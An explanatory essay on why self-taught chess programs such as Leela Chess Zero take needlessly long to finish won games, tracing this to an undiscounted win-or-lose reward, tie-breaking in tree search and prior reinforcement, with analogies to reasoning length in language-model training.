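# Why game-playing agents may be slow to finish won games: indifference among equally rewarded wins

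## What are slow wins, and what are the two explanations of them?

A slow win is a game that one side has effectively won but takes far longer than necessary to finish. Chess programs that learned by playing against themselves do this often enough that computer chess followers call it "trolling". The best-known examples come from Leela Chess Zero (Leela or Lc0), a free program that volunteers have developed since 2018, modeled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program for chess, Go and shogi. Leela has beaten the strongest conventional engines in championship matches, so its trouble with simple endings is odd. The slow wins may be an accident of a training scheme that rewards every win equally, or training may have given the program something like a preference for long games.

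In a June 2020 game, Leela played White against Stockfish 11, then the leading conventional engine. After thirty moves, White was clearly winning. Stockfish evaluated its own side as more than ten pawns down, and Leela's evaluation favored White even more. Leela passed over a strong queen check on move 31 and took more than 180 further moves to give mate. The programmer who had staged the game then replayed it from move 31 with Stockfish playing both sides. Stockfish began with the queen check, had found a forced mate by move 43, and delivered it on move 52, having needed 22 moves to win.

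The same programmer, Oliver Brausch, had run a similar game a month earlier and posted it to *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*, the forum thread of corres and Blass (2018). He considered it won from move 40, but Leela didn't mate until move 192. By move 123 Stockfish had only its king left, against Leela's king, knight and pawn. When the pawn reached the far end of the board, Leela promoted it to a rook instead of a queen. Eight moves later it moved the rook off the file where it guarded the knight, and Stockfish's king took the knight. Mating with king and rook against king is a beginner's exercise that never needs more than sixteen moves with best play, but Leela took forty-nine. Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw once both sides have made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so Leela had one move to spare. Brausch thought Leela sacrificed pieces for nothing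 until the fifty-move rule threatened and then played properly, as if it were torturing the loser.

Leela already had this reputation. On 23 August 2018, in preliminary testing for a Chess.com computer tournament, it played an engine named Chiron. According to The Wire Science's *The Chess Player That Mocked Her Opponent*, Leela could force mate in 20 moves but didn't. It sacrificed its queen twice, promoted a pawn to a piece weaker than a queen, and gave away a rook and a knight before it mated. Daniel Rensch, an International Master who was Chess.com's chief chess officer, presented the game in *The Day Leela Changed Computer Chess* under the question "Can an artificial intelligence learn to troll?" He asked it playfully, but it is a serious question.

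### How Leela learns and chooses

Leela learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) improves by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number as a reward, and an update then makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely. Leela receives only a terminal reward, which comes at the end of the game and is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, and -1 for a loss. It gets no extra reward for capturing a queen or winning quickly. It learns through self-play, playing both sides of millions of games and learning from the results.

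The total reward of one game is its return. A designer can make later rewards worth less by using a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the reward once for each step before it arrives. With a factor of 0.99 per move, a win 20 moves away is worth about 0.82 and a win 200 moves away about 0.13. With a factor of 1, the usual choice for programs of this type, both are worth 1.

The value of a position is the expected return from it under a given way of playing on. Nobody can compute true values for the whole of chess, so Leela estimates them with a neural network, as *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) describes. The network has two main outputs, a design Leela took from AlphaZero. The policy output gives each move a probability, called its prior, before any search begins. The value output estimates how the game will end, and the Chess Programming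 Wiki equates it with a winning probability. If Leela's score rises from +20 to +30, the network's estimated chance of winning has risen, but mate may be no nearer.

Before it moves, Leela also runs a tree search. It explores moves one branch at a time, favours those with a high prior or a good average value so far, and uses the value output to evaluate the positions it reaches. Stockfish searches too, by a different method. It ranks a near mate above a distant one, but Leela's reward doesn't distinguish between them.

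### Indifference or a preference for prolonging

One explanation of the slow wins is indifference. An agent that receives +1 whether it wins in 20 moves or 200 has no reason to prefer either win. This provably follows from the form of the reward, given a few conditions. In a won position, there are often many moves that keep the win. Their true values are tied, so something arbitrary decides between them, such as a small error in the network's estimate or a slightly higher prior. The tie-breaker has no particular connection with speed, so the agent wanders, and a 200-move game is the result of many accidental detours.

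The rival explanation is that the agent has learned to prefer longer wins. It would then consistently choose the longer of two equally certain wins, and would still do so if this left it slightly worse off. "Trolling", "mocking" and "torturing" are colourful names for such a preference, but it needn't involve any attitude to the opponent and could just be a habit that training happened to reinforce.

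People who know Leela well describe its slow wins both ways, as a preference and as indifference. In *TCEC S17 SUper FInal report*, an account on the project's own site of the 2020 match that Leela won against Stockfish by 52.5 to 47.5, glbchess64 wrote that Leela "likes to grind down the opponent instead of going for the quickest mate". Taken literally, this describes a preference. A user in the forum thread *Endgame analysis* thought that when there are many ways to win, Leela doesn't feel the need to find the best one, which describes indifference in the language of feelings. Neither writer was trying to settle the matter, so their wording shouldn't count as evidence for either explanation.

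Watching the games doesn't show which explanation is right either. In the rook ending of Brausch's May game, Leela's score fell from about +70 to about +7 as the fifty-move limit came closer, then rose to +128 on move 186, six moves before mate. An indifferent agent could well play like this, because only the danger of a draw makes one winning move better than another. But so could an agent that preferred long games and still wanted to win them, since it would shuffle for as long as the rules allowed and mate just in time. Adding a tiny bonus for the shorter win would distinguish the two. An indifferent agent that can tell which win is shorter would take the bonus, while an agent with a real preference for prolonging the game would turn it down, at least if it were small enough.

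### How the forums divided

Some people on the computer-chess forums thought slow wins needed little explanation. In the discussion of the June game, one participant argued that winning earlier doesn't matter, since a win counts one point at any length. Leela would learn to mate sooner if the rules gave 1 point for a win in 100 moves, 1.1 for a win in 90 and 1.2 for a win in 80.

Su (2019), in *Lc0 ... the GOOD and the BAD*, had already made a more technical version of this argument. Su suspected that the search gives every winning line the same value, and proposed a bonus for shorter lines that would be large enough to break ties but too small to affect the main evaluation. Su seems to have imagined a search that plays each line out to the end of the game, whereas Leela's search stops early and relies on the value output. The explanation still holds, because the network learns its estimates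 from results that don't record how long the game took. The project later adopted a similar remedy, an extra output that predicts how many moves remain, which was announced in Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020).

Not everyone accepted that speed was irrelevant. In the later part of the endgame thread (Brausch and MikeGL, 2020), one contributor asked who cares whether the program picks a mate in 10 or a mate in 30, and another replied that a quick win is a matter of efficiency as well as looks. It is fair to complain that slow wins waste electricity and try people's patience, but the reward included neither. An objection from the June discussion is stronger. A hundred pointless moves will sometimes lead to a position where a deep-searching opponent finds a draw. In those cases delay loses points, so the claim that speed earns nothing is too simple.

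Others blamed the search, saying that Leela doesn't look far enough ahead to see the mate. The record of the May game partly supports this. Leela's reported search depth was six to eight half-moves for most of the rook ending, while a sixteen-move mate takes thirty-one. I would not treat this explanation as a competitor to indifference, though.

The two explanations of slow wins, shallow search and a reward that is the same for every win, work together. A program whose search is too shallow to find a mate could still steer towards positions where mate is close if faster wins earned a higher reward. When all wins earn the same reward, even a program that finds both a mate in five and a mate in fifteen has no incentive to choose the faster one.

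One contributor to the 2020 thread also recalled that a version of Komodo with the same general kind of tree search was slow to finish won endgames, and that its developers attributed this to the search combined with tablebases. That version was not a self-taught neural network. If the recollection is right, at least one program won slowly even though it could not have learned to prefer slow wins.

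In *Theory*, a Chess.com post about the Chiron game, SmurfOnSteroids suggested that Leela made the sacrifices deliberately, to save itself calculation. He compared them with his own habits in blitz chess, where he clears the board and promotes to a rook because a hasty queen move can stalemate the opponent and throw away the win. Part of this is plausible, since a network that had seen stalemates in self-play might well rate a board without queens as slightly safer. But Leela's reward has no term for effort saved, and the theory attributes a tired human's motives to the program. Another user replied that this was anthropomorphism "to a hilarious degree" and that the cause was a faulty tablebase set-up.

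A tablebase is a database with the exact result of every chess position that has few enough pieces. Some formats also hold the distance to mate. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Tablebase support and Leela weirdness in endgame* (2018), Leela had just gained access to tables that listed only win, draw or loss, and could consult them only for positions immediately after a capture or a pawn move. Suppose there are seven pieces on the board and Leela estimates its chance of winning at 99%. If giving up a piece leads to a six-piece position that the table lists as won, which counts as 100%, Leela gives up the piece. It then has to win the harder position without help, and Leela's developers admitted that it quite often drew or even lost games this way.

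This explains the sacrifices against Chiron better than mockery does. It also closely fits indifference, since the engine gave up a piece and accepted any number of extra moves for one more percentage point of apparent certainty. The most famous slow win is a poor guide to the others, because its oddest moves probably came from a half-finished feature. Brausch's games are harder to classify because he reported his hardware and time control in May 2020, but not whether Leela had tablebases.

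## Why does an undiscounted win-or-lose reward give no reason to win sooner?

In the tablebase episode, an extra percentage point in the estimated chance of winning outweighed any number of extra moves. This follows arithmetically from the reward, which is the same however long a win takes.

The idea is much older than self-taught programs. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, imagined a machine that could score every position exactly: +1 if won, 0 if drawn and -1 if lost. The machine would score the position after each legal move and pick the move with the highest score, "or one of the set" if several shared it. Shannon didn't say how it should pick from the set, and for his purpose it made no difference. For players of unlimited intellect, he wrote, "a smallest winning advantage is as good as mate in one". Two such players would look at the starting position and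 either agree a draw or have one resign.

### From the reward to the tie

Let z be the terminal reward, T the number of moves until the game ends, and γ the discount factor. The agent receives nothing before the end, so the return has a single term:

return = γ^T × z

If γ is 1, then γ^T is also 1 for every T, and the return is just z, however long the game lasts. Averaging over possible games doesn't bring the length back in, because the value of a position is then

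value = (probability of winning) − (probability of losing)

with draws contributing 0. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, proved a general version of this step. They considered games with several agents and chance events, in which an agent gets 1 if it has met its objective by the end and 0 if it hasn't. The expected reward is exactly the probability of meeting the objective.

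Suppose an agent can force a win in a chess position, and two moves keep that win. The fastest mate is 5 moves away after one and 50 moves away after the other. The agent can still force a win after either move, so under best play both have a value of exactly 1. Both moves are optimal because 1 is the largest reward in the game. The same is true of every other winning move, including one that shifts a rook sideways for no purpose. A progress move, meaning a winning move that shortens the distance to the win, therefore has no higher value than any other winning move.

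Because every win earns the same reward, the agent also has no reason to delay. A win in 200 moves still returns 1, so an agent that reduced its chance of winning even slightly to prolong the game would lower its expected return. Unlike a win-or-lose chess reward, some rewards do increase with duration. In a classic exercise where a cart has to keep a pole balanced, the agent can receive +1 for every step the pole stays up, which gives it a reason to keep going.

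In a well-known textbook exercise, a designer wants a robot to learn to escape from a maze. The robot gets +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, and its goal is to maximize the undiscounted total. After a long period of training, it is no better at escaping than when it began, because every escape earns 1, however long it takes. In a finite maze with no traps, even a robot that turns at random will eventually get out with probability 1. The untrained robot therefore already has the highest possible expected return, and training can't raise it. A penalty of -1 for every step spent in the maze would give the robot a reason to escape quickly, as the designer wanted.

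For chess, the same textbook recommends this win-or-lose reward, which gives quick and slow wins the same value. This is good advice because a program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take pieces and lose the game. But it assumes that the designer cares only about winning. A designer who also wants short games has to include that in the reward.

Unlike the robot in the maze, a chess program doesn't beat a competent opponent by moving randomly, so it has a lot to learn before it wins anything. But once it is so far ahead that almost any sensible move wins, its situation is much like the robot's.

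### The conditions

The exact tie needs all of the following:

- Every win earns the same reward. The forum proposal to award more points for quicker wins would break the tie.
- The discount factor is exactly 1.
- Moves carry no cost or bonus of their own. If the agent received an extra amount c on every move, the return would be z + cT. Any negative c, however tiny, would favour the shorter of two certain wins, and any positive c would favour the longer.
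- The game ends. An agent that shuffles its pieces forever never receives the +1, so never finishing is worse than finishing late.
- The moves carry the same probability of winning.

The reward, the discount and any penalty per move are part of the training set-up, so anyone can look them up for a program with published methods. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the same reward for AlphaZero as for Leela, and the quantity that AlphaZero's training minimizes has no term for the length of the game.

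Designers sometimes discount rewards for reasons unrelated to speed. According to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a discount factor below 1 often makes neural network training more stable, even when the objective itself includes no discount. A program's discount factor is therefore worth checking even if its reward was purely win-or-lose, because it could have given the program a reason to win sooner that its designers never intended.

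A discount also gives the losing player a reason to hold out, because a later loss counts for less than an earlier one. Without a discount, every loss is worth -1 regardless of when it comes, so a player facing certain defeat has no reason to delay it.

Chess meets the requirement that the game ends because, as Shannon pointed out, the fifty-move rule makes every game finite. But the rule does this by allowing a draw, which is worth 0. In training AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues added a second limit by stopping chess and shogi games that went on too long and scoring them as draws. Close to either limit, an idle move is worth less than a progress move because it reduces the probability of winning. The network could account for this because its inputs included the total number of moves played and the number of moves without progress. Leela's play in Brausch's rook ending fits this pattern.

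### When one win is surer than the other

In real games, the condition that fails most often is equal probability of winning. Suppose an agent can choose between a line that wins in 10 moves with probability 0.97 and a line that wins in 40 moves with probability 0.99, with every other result counted as 0. The undiscounted agent strictly prefers the slower line because it is more likely to win, and would still prefer it if it took 400 moves.

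The agent would choose the slower win for the extra two percentage points in its chance of winning, and the thirty extra moves would be a side effect. Someone who saw it repeatedly choose slower wins might mistake this for a preference for long games. A record of such choices is therefore weak evidence of that preference unless the quick and slow wins were equally certain.

A discount changes the comparison:

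| Discount factor | Win in 10 moves, probability 0.97 | Win in 40 moves, probability 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.970 | 0.990 |
| 0.9999 | 0.969 | 0.986 |
| 0.999 | 0.960 | 0.951 |
| 0.99 | 0.877 | 0.662 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, a common choice in reinforcement learning, the quick line has a much higher expected reward. Even a factor of 0.999 reverses the undiscounted order, and the two lines are equal at about 0.9993. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) drew the same distinction for an agent that gets a payoff of 1 for completing a task and nothing otherwise. With a factor of 1, the expected payoff is the success rate and the agent is "solely interested in termination". With a lower factor, the agent is interested in fast termination and may prefer actions that succeed less often if they finish sooner.

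Discounting favours earlier wins only because games vary in length. Adalat and colleagues proved that if every game lasted the same number of steps, discounting would multiply every expected return by the same constant and leave their ranking unchanged. With a discount factor of 1, the expected return is simply the probability of winning.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a discount as a fixed chance that the interaction ends at the next step. A factor of 0.99 is like a 1% chance on each move that the game stops and nobody scores. A 10-move plan would then have about a 90% chance of finishing, and a 40-move plan about 67%.

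The indifference argument doesn't fully hold for an agent that makes mistakes, because such an agent has a reason to win sooner even if its reward doesn't depend on speed. Suppose that an undiscounted agent has a small chance on each move of throwing away a won game. Its probability of winning then shrinks with every move, as it would if someone might knock over the board, so its mistakes act as a discount. If it turns a win into a draw once in every 10,000 moves, a 20-move win has a value of about 0.998 and a 200-move win about 0.980. The forum objection about wasted moves is therefore correct.

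How much finishing sooner improves the chance of winning depends on the position. When a program is ahead by a queen and a rook, the chance of a fatal mistake may be so close to zero that 20 moves and 200 moves are almost equally safe. In a delicate pawn ending, the difference could be large. The fastest route is also not always the safest, since a quick mating attack may leave more room for error than a slow exchange of pieces. With perfect play, fast and slow wins have exactly the same expected reward. For a real program in an easily won position, the expected rewards are nearly the same, and the difference may be smaller than the error in the program's estimates.

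### What a very slight discount does

The table might suggest that anyone who wants fast wins must accept fewer of them. That isn't so if the discount is slight enough. Write the discount factor as 1 − ε, where ε is a small positive number. For small ε, (1 − ε)^T is approximately 1 − εT. Let p be the probability that a given way of playing wins, and let L be the average length of the games it wins. With losses and draws counted as 0,

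value = p − εpL + (terms of order ε²)

The leading term, p, is the probability of winning and doesn't depend on ε. If two ways of playing differ in p, that difference outweighs the other terms when ε is small enough. If they have the same p, the leading terms cancel, and the one with the smaller L ranks higher. A very slight discount therefore ranks ways of playing by their probability of winning and uses speed only to break ties.

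In the example, the slow line's probability of winning is 0.02 higher, but its length adds an extra penalty of 29.9ε. The two amounts are equal when ε is about 0.0007, which agrees with the crossing point near 0.9993.

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, proved this result for tasks with a maximum length and a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Their formula has L − 1 where the formula above has L, because they leave the first step undiscounted. They showed that any policy (a complete way of choosing actions) that remains optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1 maximizes the probability of success and, among the policies that do so, has the shortest average successful run. They also built a small problem to show what can go wrong when the discount factor is further from 1. Two of its policies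 always succeed, taking between three and four steps on average, and a third takes two steps but succeeds only some of the time. The faster of the two reliable policies is optimal under a slight discount, but a heavy discount can make the unreliable policy optimal.

The discount factor may have to be very close to 1. Adalat and colleagues show that for tasks lasting at most H steps, a discount factor of at least (1 − ξ)^(1/H) keeps the discounted return within ξ of the true probability of success. The best policy under that discount therefore has a probability of success at most ξ below the best achievable. For games of up to 200 moves and a loss of at most one percentage point, the bound is about 0.99995. This bound holds for every game of that length, so a lower factor may also work in a particular game.

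Speed can also be a separate objective. *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that minimizes the expected number of steps to a target while guaranteeing the best possible probability of reaching it. The paper compares this method with existing software that optimizes only the probability. The second objective is needed because a strategy with the highest probability of reaching the target does not necessarily have the lowest expected number of steps.

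Any discount, however slight, breaks an exact tie between certain wins in favour of the shorter one, so the indifference holds only when there is no discount. But the advantage can be too small for a program to detect. At a discount factor of 0.99995 per move, a certain win in 20 moves is worth only about 0.009 more than a certain win in 200. A network whose estimates are off by a percentage point or two could easily rank the two wins in the wrong order.

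### What the reward ranks and what a trained network does

The derivation concerns how the reward ranks different ways of playing. A trained network's play comes from weights adjusted during training, so it may favor faster or slower wins even though the reward ranks them equally.

Training adjusts AlphaZero's value output to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and the game's final result. From the winner's side, the target is +1 for every position in a win, whether the game lasts 20 moves or 200. Predicting the average result minimises the average squared error, so a perfectly trained value output would reflect speed only where speed affected the chances of winning. A real network's errors might make it slightly more confident in positions close to mate, and the program would then finish faster than its reward requires. The errors could also favour quiet positions far from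 mate. Either pattern would be consistent with the derivation, which doesn't determine how long any particular game will last.

An undiscounted win-or-lose reward is the same for a fast win and a slow one, so the program can't have learned to delay because delay earned a higher reward. This rules out the simplest version of the claim that the program prefers to prolong games. But a habit of delay could arise in some other way, and if it didn't make the program win less often, training on this reward would not discourage it. The same is true of a habit of playing fast. The equal reward therefore doesn't establish that the agent is indifferent between fast and slow wins, and showing that would take evidence about the agent itself.

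Ayoub and colleagues have some evidence of this type from language models rather than games. They trained models to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems, with a reward for a correct final answer, both with and without a discount on the length of the reasoning. Without the discount, a correct answer after 100 words of reasoning earned as much as one after 1,000. On a set of school-level problems, the discount cut the average response of Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct from about 218 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 170, while accuracy stayed at 91.1%. Llama 3 8B-Instruct went from about 125 tokens to 109, again with almost no change in accuracy. On another model, stronger discounts shortened responses further but could reduce accuracy, the same reversal as in the chess example.

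The equal accuracy is a little less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose each model's discount from settings that had matched the undiscounted accuracy during training. Even so, the undiscounted models wrote more than they needed to, and a modest incentive was enough to shorten their answers. Indifference to length would explain this, but so would a weak preference for long answers, if the discount was strong enough to overcome it.

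## What decides the move when the values are tied?

A chess program has to play something even when its reward ranks ten moves equally. Some agents play the move with the highest estimated value. AlphaZero and Leela play according to how often their search visited each move. Other agents don't search and choose moves directly from a network's output probabilities. Any of these designs can settle a tie by accident, but the source of the accident differs between them.

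### Picking the highest estimate

Suppose two moves both have a true value of 1, and the agent's estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the two errors are independent and follow the same distribution, the moves are equally likely to get the higher estimate, so the agent plays each half the time.

The difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √2, or about 0.028. If one move has a real advantage of 0.001 and the errors are normally distributed, the better move gets the higher estimate with probability Φ(0.001/0.028), or about 51%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the agent to be right 95% of the time, the real advantage would have to be about 0.047. At a discount factor of 0.99995, a 20-move win has an advantage of 0.009 over a 200-move win, so this agent would choose the faster win only about 62% of the time.

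The action gap is the difference in true value between the best action and the alternative. Farahmand used it in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* to explain why agents often perform almost perfectly while their value estimates are still poor. If both estimates are off by less than half the gap, the agent picks the right action, and more accurate estimates wouldn't change its choice. If the gap is tiny, the agent may well pick the wrong action, but it loses very little value. In his example, a random walk along a chain of 500 states, the loss from acting on the estimates shrank at 1.85 times the exponential rate at which the errors shrank.

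Exact ties add nothing to Farahmand's measure of loss, because both actions are optimal. He lets the agent choose between equal estimates "in an arbitrary deterministic manner", much as Shannon let his machine pick any of the tied moves. In an undiscounted game, though, two winning moves can be equal in value and still lead to games that differ in length by a hundred moves.

Small gaps between action values can produce a lot of aimless behaviour, as a bicycle simulation shows. In *Increasing the Action Gap*, Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015) had an agent balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal one kilometre away. Each step lasted a hundredth of a second and a successful ride took at least 50,000 steps, so no single action affected the outcome much. The agent stored its values on a coarse grid, which made the estimates inaccurate between grid points. With the standard learning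 rule, the early policies would "circle the goal forever". A modified rule, which widens the gaps by lowering the estimated values of inferior actions, produced successful rides much sooner. The task was the same under both rules, so the circling came from errors in the estimates, not from a reward for circling.

The comparison with chess is imperfect, because the circling agent was losing reward and a program that mates on move 192 is not. The remedy also doesn't carry over to exact ties. Bellemare and colleagues guarantee only that their rule leaves a gap at least as large as the true one, which is zero for a tie.

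### Search and the pull of the prior

An AlphaZero-style program doesn't simply play the move with the highest estimate. Programmers call each pass of its tree search a simulation, and the formula for choosing which move to explore next PUCT. As Grill and colleagues (2020) give it in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, the search explores the move a with the largest

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

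Here Q(a) is the average value the search has found after move a, P(a) is the network's prior for a, n(a) is the number of visits to a, N is the total number of visits to all moves, and c is an exploration constant. The second term is a bonus for moves with high priors and few visits.

If Q, c and √N are the same for every move, the search always explores the move with the largest P(a) / (1 + n(a)). Each visit lowers the visited move's ratio, until another move has a larger one. The ratios therefore stay nearly equal, so 1 + n(a) stays roughly proportional to P(a). A move with a prior of 0.6 ends up with about 60% of the visits, and the values don't affect the split.

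Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, derive a formula that also covers unequal values. They drop the 1 from the denominator, which matters little after many visits, and use the fact that the scores of all the moves approach one another as the search goes on. If u is the common score, then

share of visits for a = (c / √N) × P(a) / (u − Q(a))

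with u set so that the shares add up to 1. When the values are equal, the denominator is the same for every move and each share equals the prior. Grill and colleagues proved that the real visit counts track this solution. They interpret it as a compromise between choosing moves with high values and staying close to the prior, in which the weight on the prior falls roughly as 1/√N.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a self-taught chess program that uses an exploration constant of 1.5 and, in one stage of training, allows 400 visits per move. With these settings, two equally valued moves with priors of 0.6 and 0.4 would get about 240 and 160 visits. At 200 visits each, their bonuses would be 1.5 × 0.6 × 20/201, or about 0.090, and 1.5 × 0.4 × 20/201, or about 0.060. The move with the lower prior would therefore need a value about 0.03 higher to be visited as often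 as the other.

The formula gives these shares for the move with the lower prior:

| Its advantage in estimated value | Share of 400 visits | Share of 10,000 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.01 | 43% | 56% |
| 0.03 | 50% | 76% |
| 0.05 | 56% | 84% |
| 0.10 | 69% | 92% |

The top row doesn't change, because no amount of searching breaks an exact tie. In the other rows, a longer search gives more weight to small differences in value, whether they are real or errors. At 400 visits, an error of 0.01 hardly matters and the prior determines the move. At 10,000 visits, the same error would be enough to reverse the order, although a longer search also averages over more positions and may well shrink the error. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) describes the two extremes, in which a very large exploration constant makes the search reproduce the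 prior and a constant near zero makes it pick the move with the highest value, as the agent with two noisy estimates does.

According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaZero then chooses a move either in proportion to the visits or greedily. If it chooses in proportion, it plays the move with 240 visits 60% of the time and the other move 40% of the time. If it chooses greedily, it always plays the move with 240 visits, so a modest lead in the prior is enough to decide the move.

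The search can favour finishing because it scores a checkmate by the actual result, which is exactly 1 for the winner, but scores a won, unfinished position by the network's estimate, which might be 0.97. A move that leads quickly to mate can therefore have a slightly higher Q. This advantage nearly disappears if the network already rates the unfinished position at 0.999, and there is none if the search doesn't reach the mate.

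Braun's own program isn't an example of indifference, because its search values faster wins more. It multiplies values by 0.99 for every half-move, so a mate five half-moves away is worth about 0.95 and one nine half-moves away about 0.91. That difference is larger than the 0.03 needed to offset the gap between priors of 0.6 and 0.4. Braun introduced discounting to make the program convert its advantages sooner, but changed several other things at about the same time and hasn't established how much the discount helped.

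### How the prior preserves an accident

Visit counts also affect later games. AlphaZero's training adjusts the policy output to match them, and the adjusted policy supplies the priors for the next searches. If two moves have equal values, a prior of 0.6 on one of them produces 60% of the visits, which then train a prior of 0.6. Nothing in this loop moves the prior back to 0.5 or towards the faster move, so a preference that arose by accident early in training can persist.

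An error too small to decide a single search can also grow over repeated rounds of training. Suppose the network overrates the move with the 0.4 prior by 0.01 relative to the other, and that training copies the visit shares exactly into the priors after each round of 400-visit searches. The move's share rises to 43% in the first round, and its higher prior then leads to more visits in the next. After about twenty rounds, its share reaches 90%.

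This calculation simplifies real training, where one network handles all positions, so an update for one position also affects others. Training on results should also push both value estimates towards 1 and shrink the error. But correcting the values doesn't restore the old prior. If the error vanished after ten rounds, the move would keep a prior of about 0.71, with nothing pushing it up or down.

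A low prior can prevent the search from ever examining a move. If one move has nearly all the prior probability and a tied move has 0.001, the tied move gets its first visit only after the favourite has had about a thousand. A 400-visit search would never visit it, even if it led to a much faster mate. Grill and colleagues point out that the policy target improves only for moves that the search has sampled at least once. AlphaZero and Braun's program both add noise to the priors during self-play so that the search visits some neglected moves. The search may then discover a better move, but if the neglected move only wins as surely as the favourite, visiting it gives the program no basis for switching.

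Self-play can also reinforce slow finishing for reasons unrelated to ties. An earlier version of Braun's program left late positions out of its main training data and searched them less deeply. It then often hit the limit on game length before it could convert winning positions. Those unfinished games received unreliable estimated results, which made the next network worse at finishing. At worst, 27–32% of games reached the limit. Finishing improved after Braun restored the missing positions and changed several other settings. This program was slow because it had learned too little about endings, but its slow wins could look much like indifference in the game records.

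### Learning without a search

A policy-gradient agent uses a network to assign a probability to each action, and usually samples its moves from those probabilities. Training raises or lowers an action's probability according to its advantage, which measures how much better the outcome was than the agent's value estimate. Suppose the estimate in a won position is 0.99 and the agent goes on to win. Measured against the final result, the action has an advantage of 0.01, whether it made progress or wasted a turn. If the estimate was 1, the advantage is zero in both cases. The result therefore gives almost no training signal in such positions, and none that favors fast play over slow play.

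In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent this way to play Generals.io, an online strategy game. Players expand their armies across a mostly hidden grid and win by capturing the enemy's general. The agent received +1 for a win and -1 for a loss, with a discount factor of exactly 1 and no reward for taking territory. It trained by playing against the current version of itself. It became superhuman, finishing first in all ten weekly standings over two months on the public ladder and winning 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games.

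Its training used a filter that, after each batch of play, kept only the quarter of the samples with the largest advantages, positive or negative, and discarded the rest. Straka and colleagues explain that many samples come from positions whose outcome is already decided, "where advantages are near zero".

They also tested how much the agent loses by ignoring these samples. Five runs kept every sample, and five runs each kept 75%, 50% and 25%. After 24 hours, the filtered groups were on average 150 to 250 Elo rating points stronger than the unfiltered group, mainly because each round of training took less time. For the same amount of play, the settings learned about equally fast. The 25% setting was erratic, with two of its five runs far behind after 24 hours, but discarding low-advantage samples clearly didn't hurt the agent much. This is good evidence that the agent learns little about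 winning from such samples. It is weaker evidence about decided positions, because the filter would also drop routine moves in a close game.

The agent's self-play games lasted about 730 turns on average, compared with about 388 for 10,000 ranked games from the public ladder. These averages aren't comparable, so the difference doesn't show that the agent delays its wins. More than a third of the ladder games ended when someone resigned, while self-play games continued until a capture or a limit of 2,048 turns, at which both sides got 0. Games between two copies of the same strong player may also last longer before one side gains a decisive advantage than games between people of unequal skill. Even then, a side with a much larger army may have to find its opponent's hidden general.

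Long games alone therefore don't show that the agent delayed its wins. Measuring delay requires knowing when each win became practically certain, and how many turns the agent then took compared with how many it needed. The average game length doesn't provide this information. The agent was also trained with an entropy bonus, a small incentive for varied play, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the win-or-lose reward.

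If the outcome gives so little guidance in won positions, the agent's habits there must come largely from something else. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026), a recent paper on language models, suggests how they might form. It studies training in which every correct answer to a problem earns 1 and every wrong answer earns 0. A model that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that varies among all the correct answers, so the reward doesn't determine which of them the model keeps giving.

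They analysed GRPO, a common method that samples a group of answers and reinforces those scoring above the group's average. A more likely answer appears more often in the sample and so receives more reinforcement, which makes it even more likely. In a toy problem with three correct outputs, they gave all outputs equal starting probabilities. Chance differences in sampling grew until one correct output dominated, which they call "collapse to an arbitrary winner". Once an alternative was too rare to appear in the samples, it could not recover.

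Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, reach a different conclusion about GRPO. In their analysis, it preserves the relative probabilities of equally rewarded answers on average, and these drift only because of chance in sampling. They do find a winner-takes-all effect in STaR, which trains a model on its own correct answers. The disagreement over GRPO seems to come from how the papers model an update. In Lochab and colleagues' model, the probabilities of common answers grow by a larger percentage than those of rare ones, while in Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's, the probabilities of all equally rewarded answers grow by the same percentage. An agent will develop strong habits quickly under the first model, and slowly and by chance under the second, although the reward is the same for all the tied answers in both.

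These results are only an analogy for games, which involve many decisions against an opponent, but they suggest when an arbitrary habit would form. GRPO reinforces correct answers only when some others in the group fail, because if every answer is correct, none is above average and the advantages are all zero. A game-playing agent could pick up a habit while it still loses some of these positions, since moves that happened to occur in its wins get reinforced. By the time it wins nearly always, the training signal has faded and no longer removes the habit.

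### Two meanings of noise

The "noise" often blamed for slow wins can mean two things. One is error that varies from position to position, so that the program overrates a quick move in one and a slow move in another. The other is an arbitrary habit fixed in one network, such as a high prior for shuffling the rook whenever the win is safe. Training did not reward either one for making games longer. Over a hundred games, varying errors would favour fast and slow moves about equally often, while a fixed habit could repeatedly favour slow ones.

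Once training ends, the program's weights are fixed, so its network gives the same position the same estimate every time. The errors that vary between positions look random only because the variation is hard to predict.

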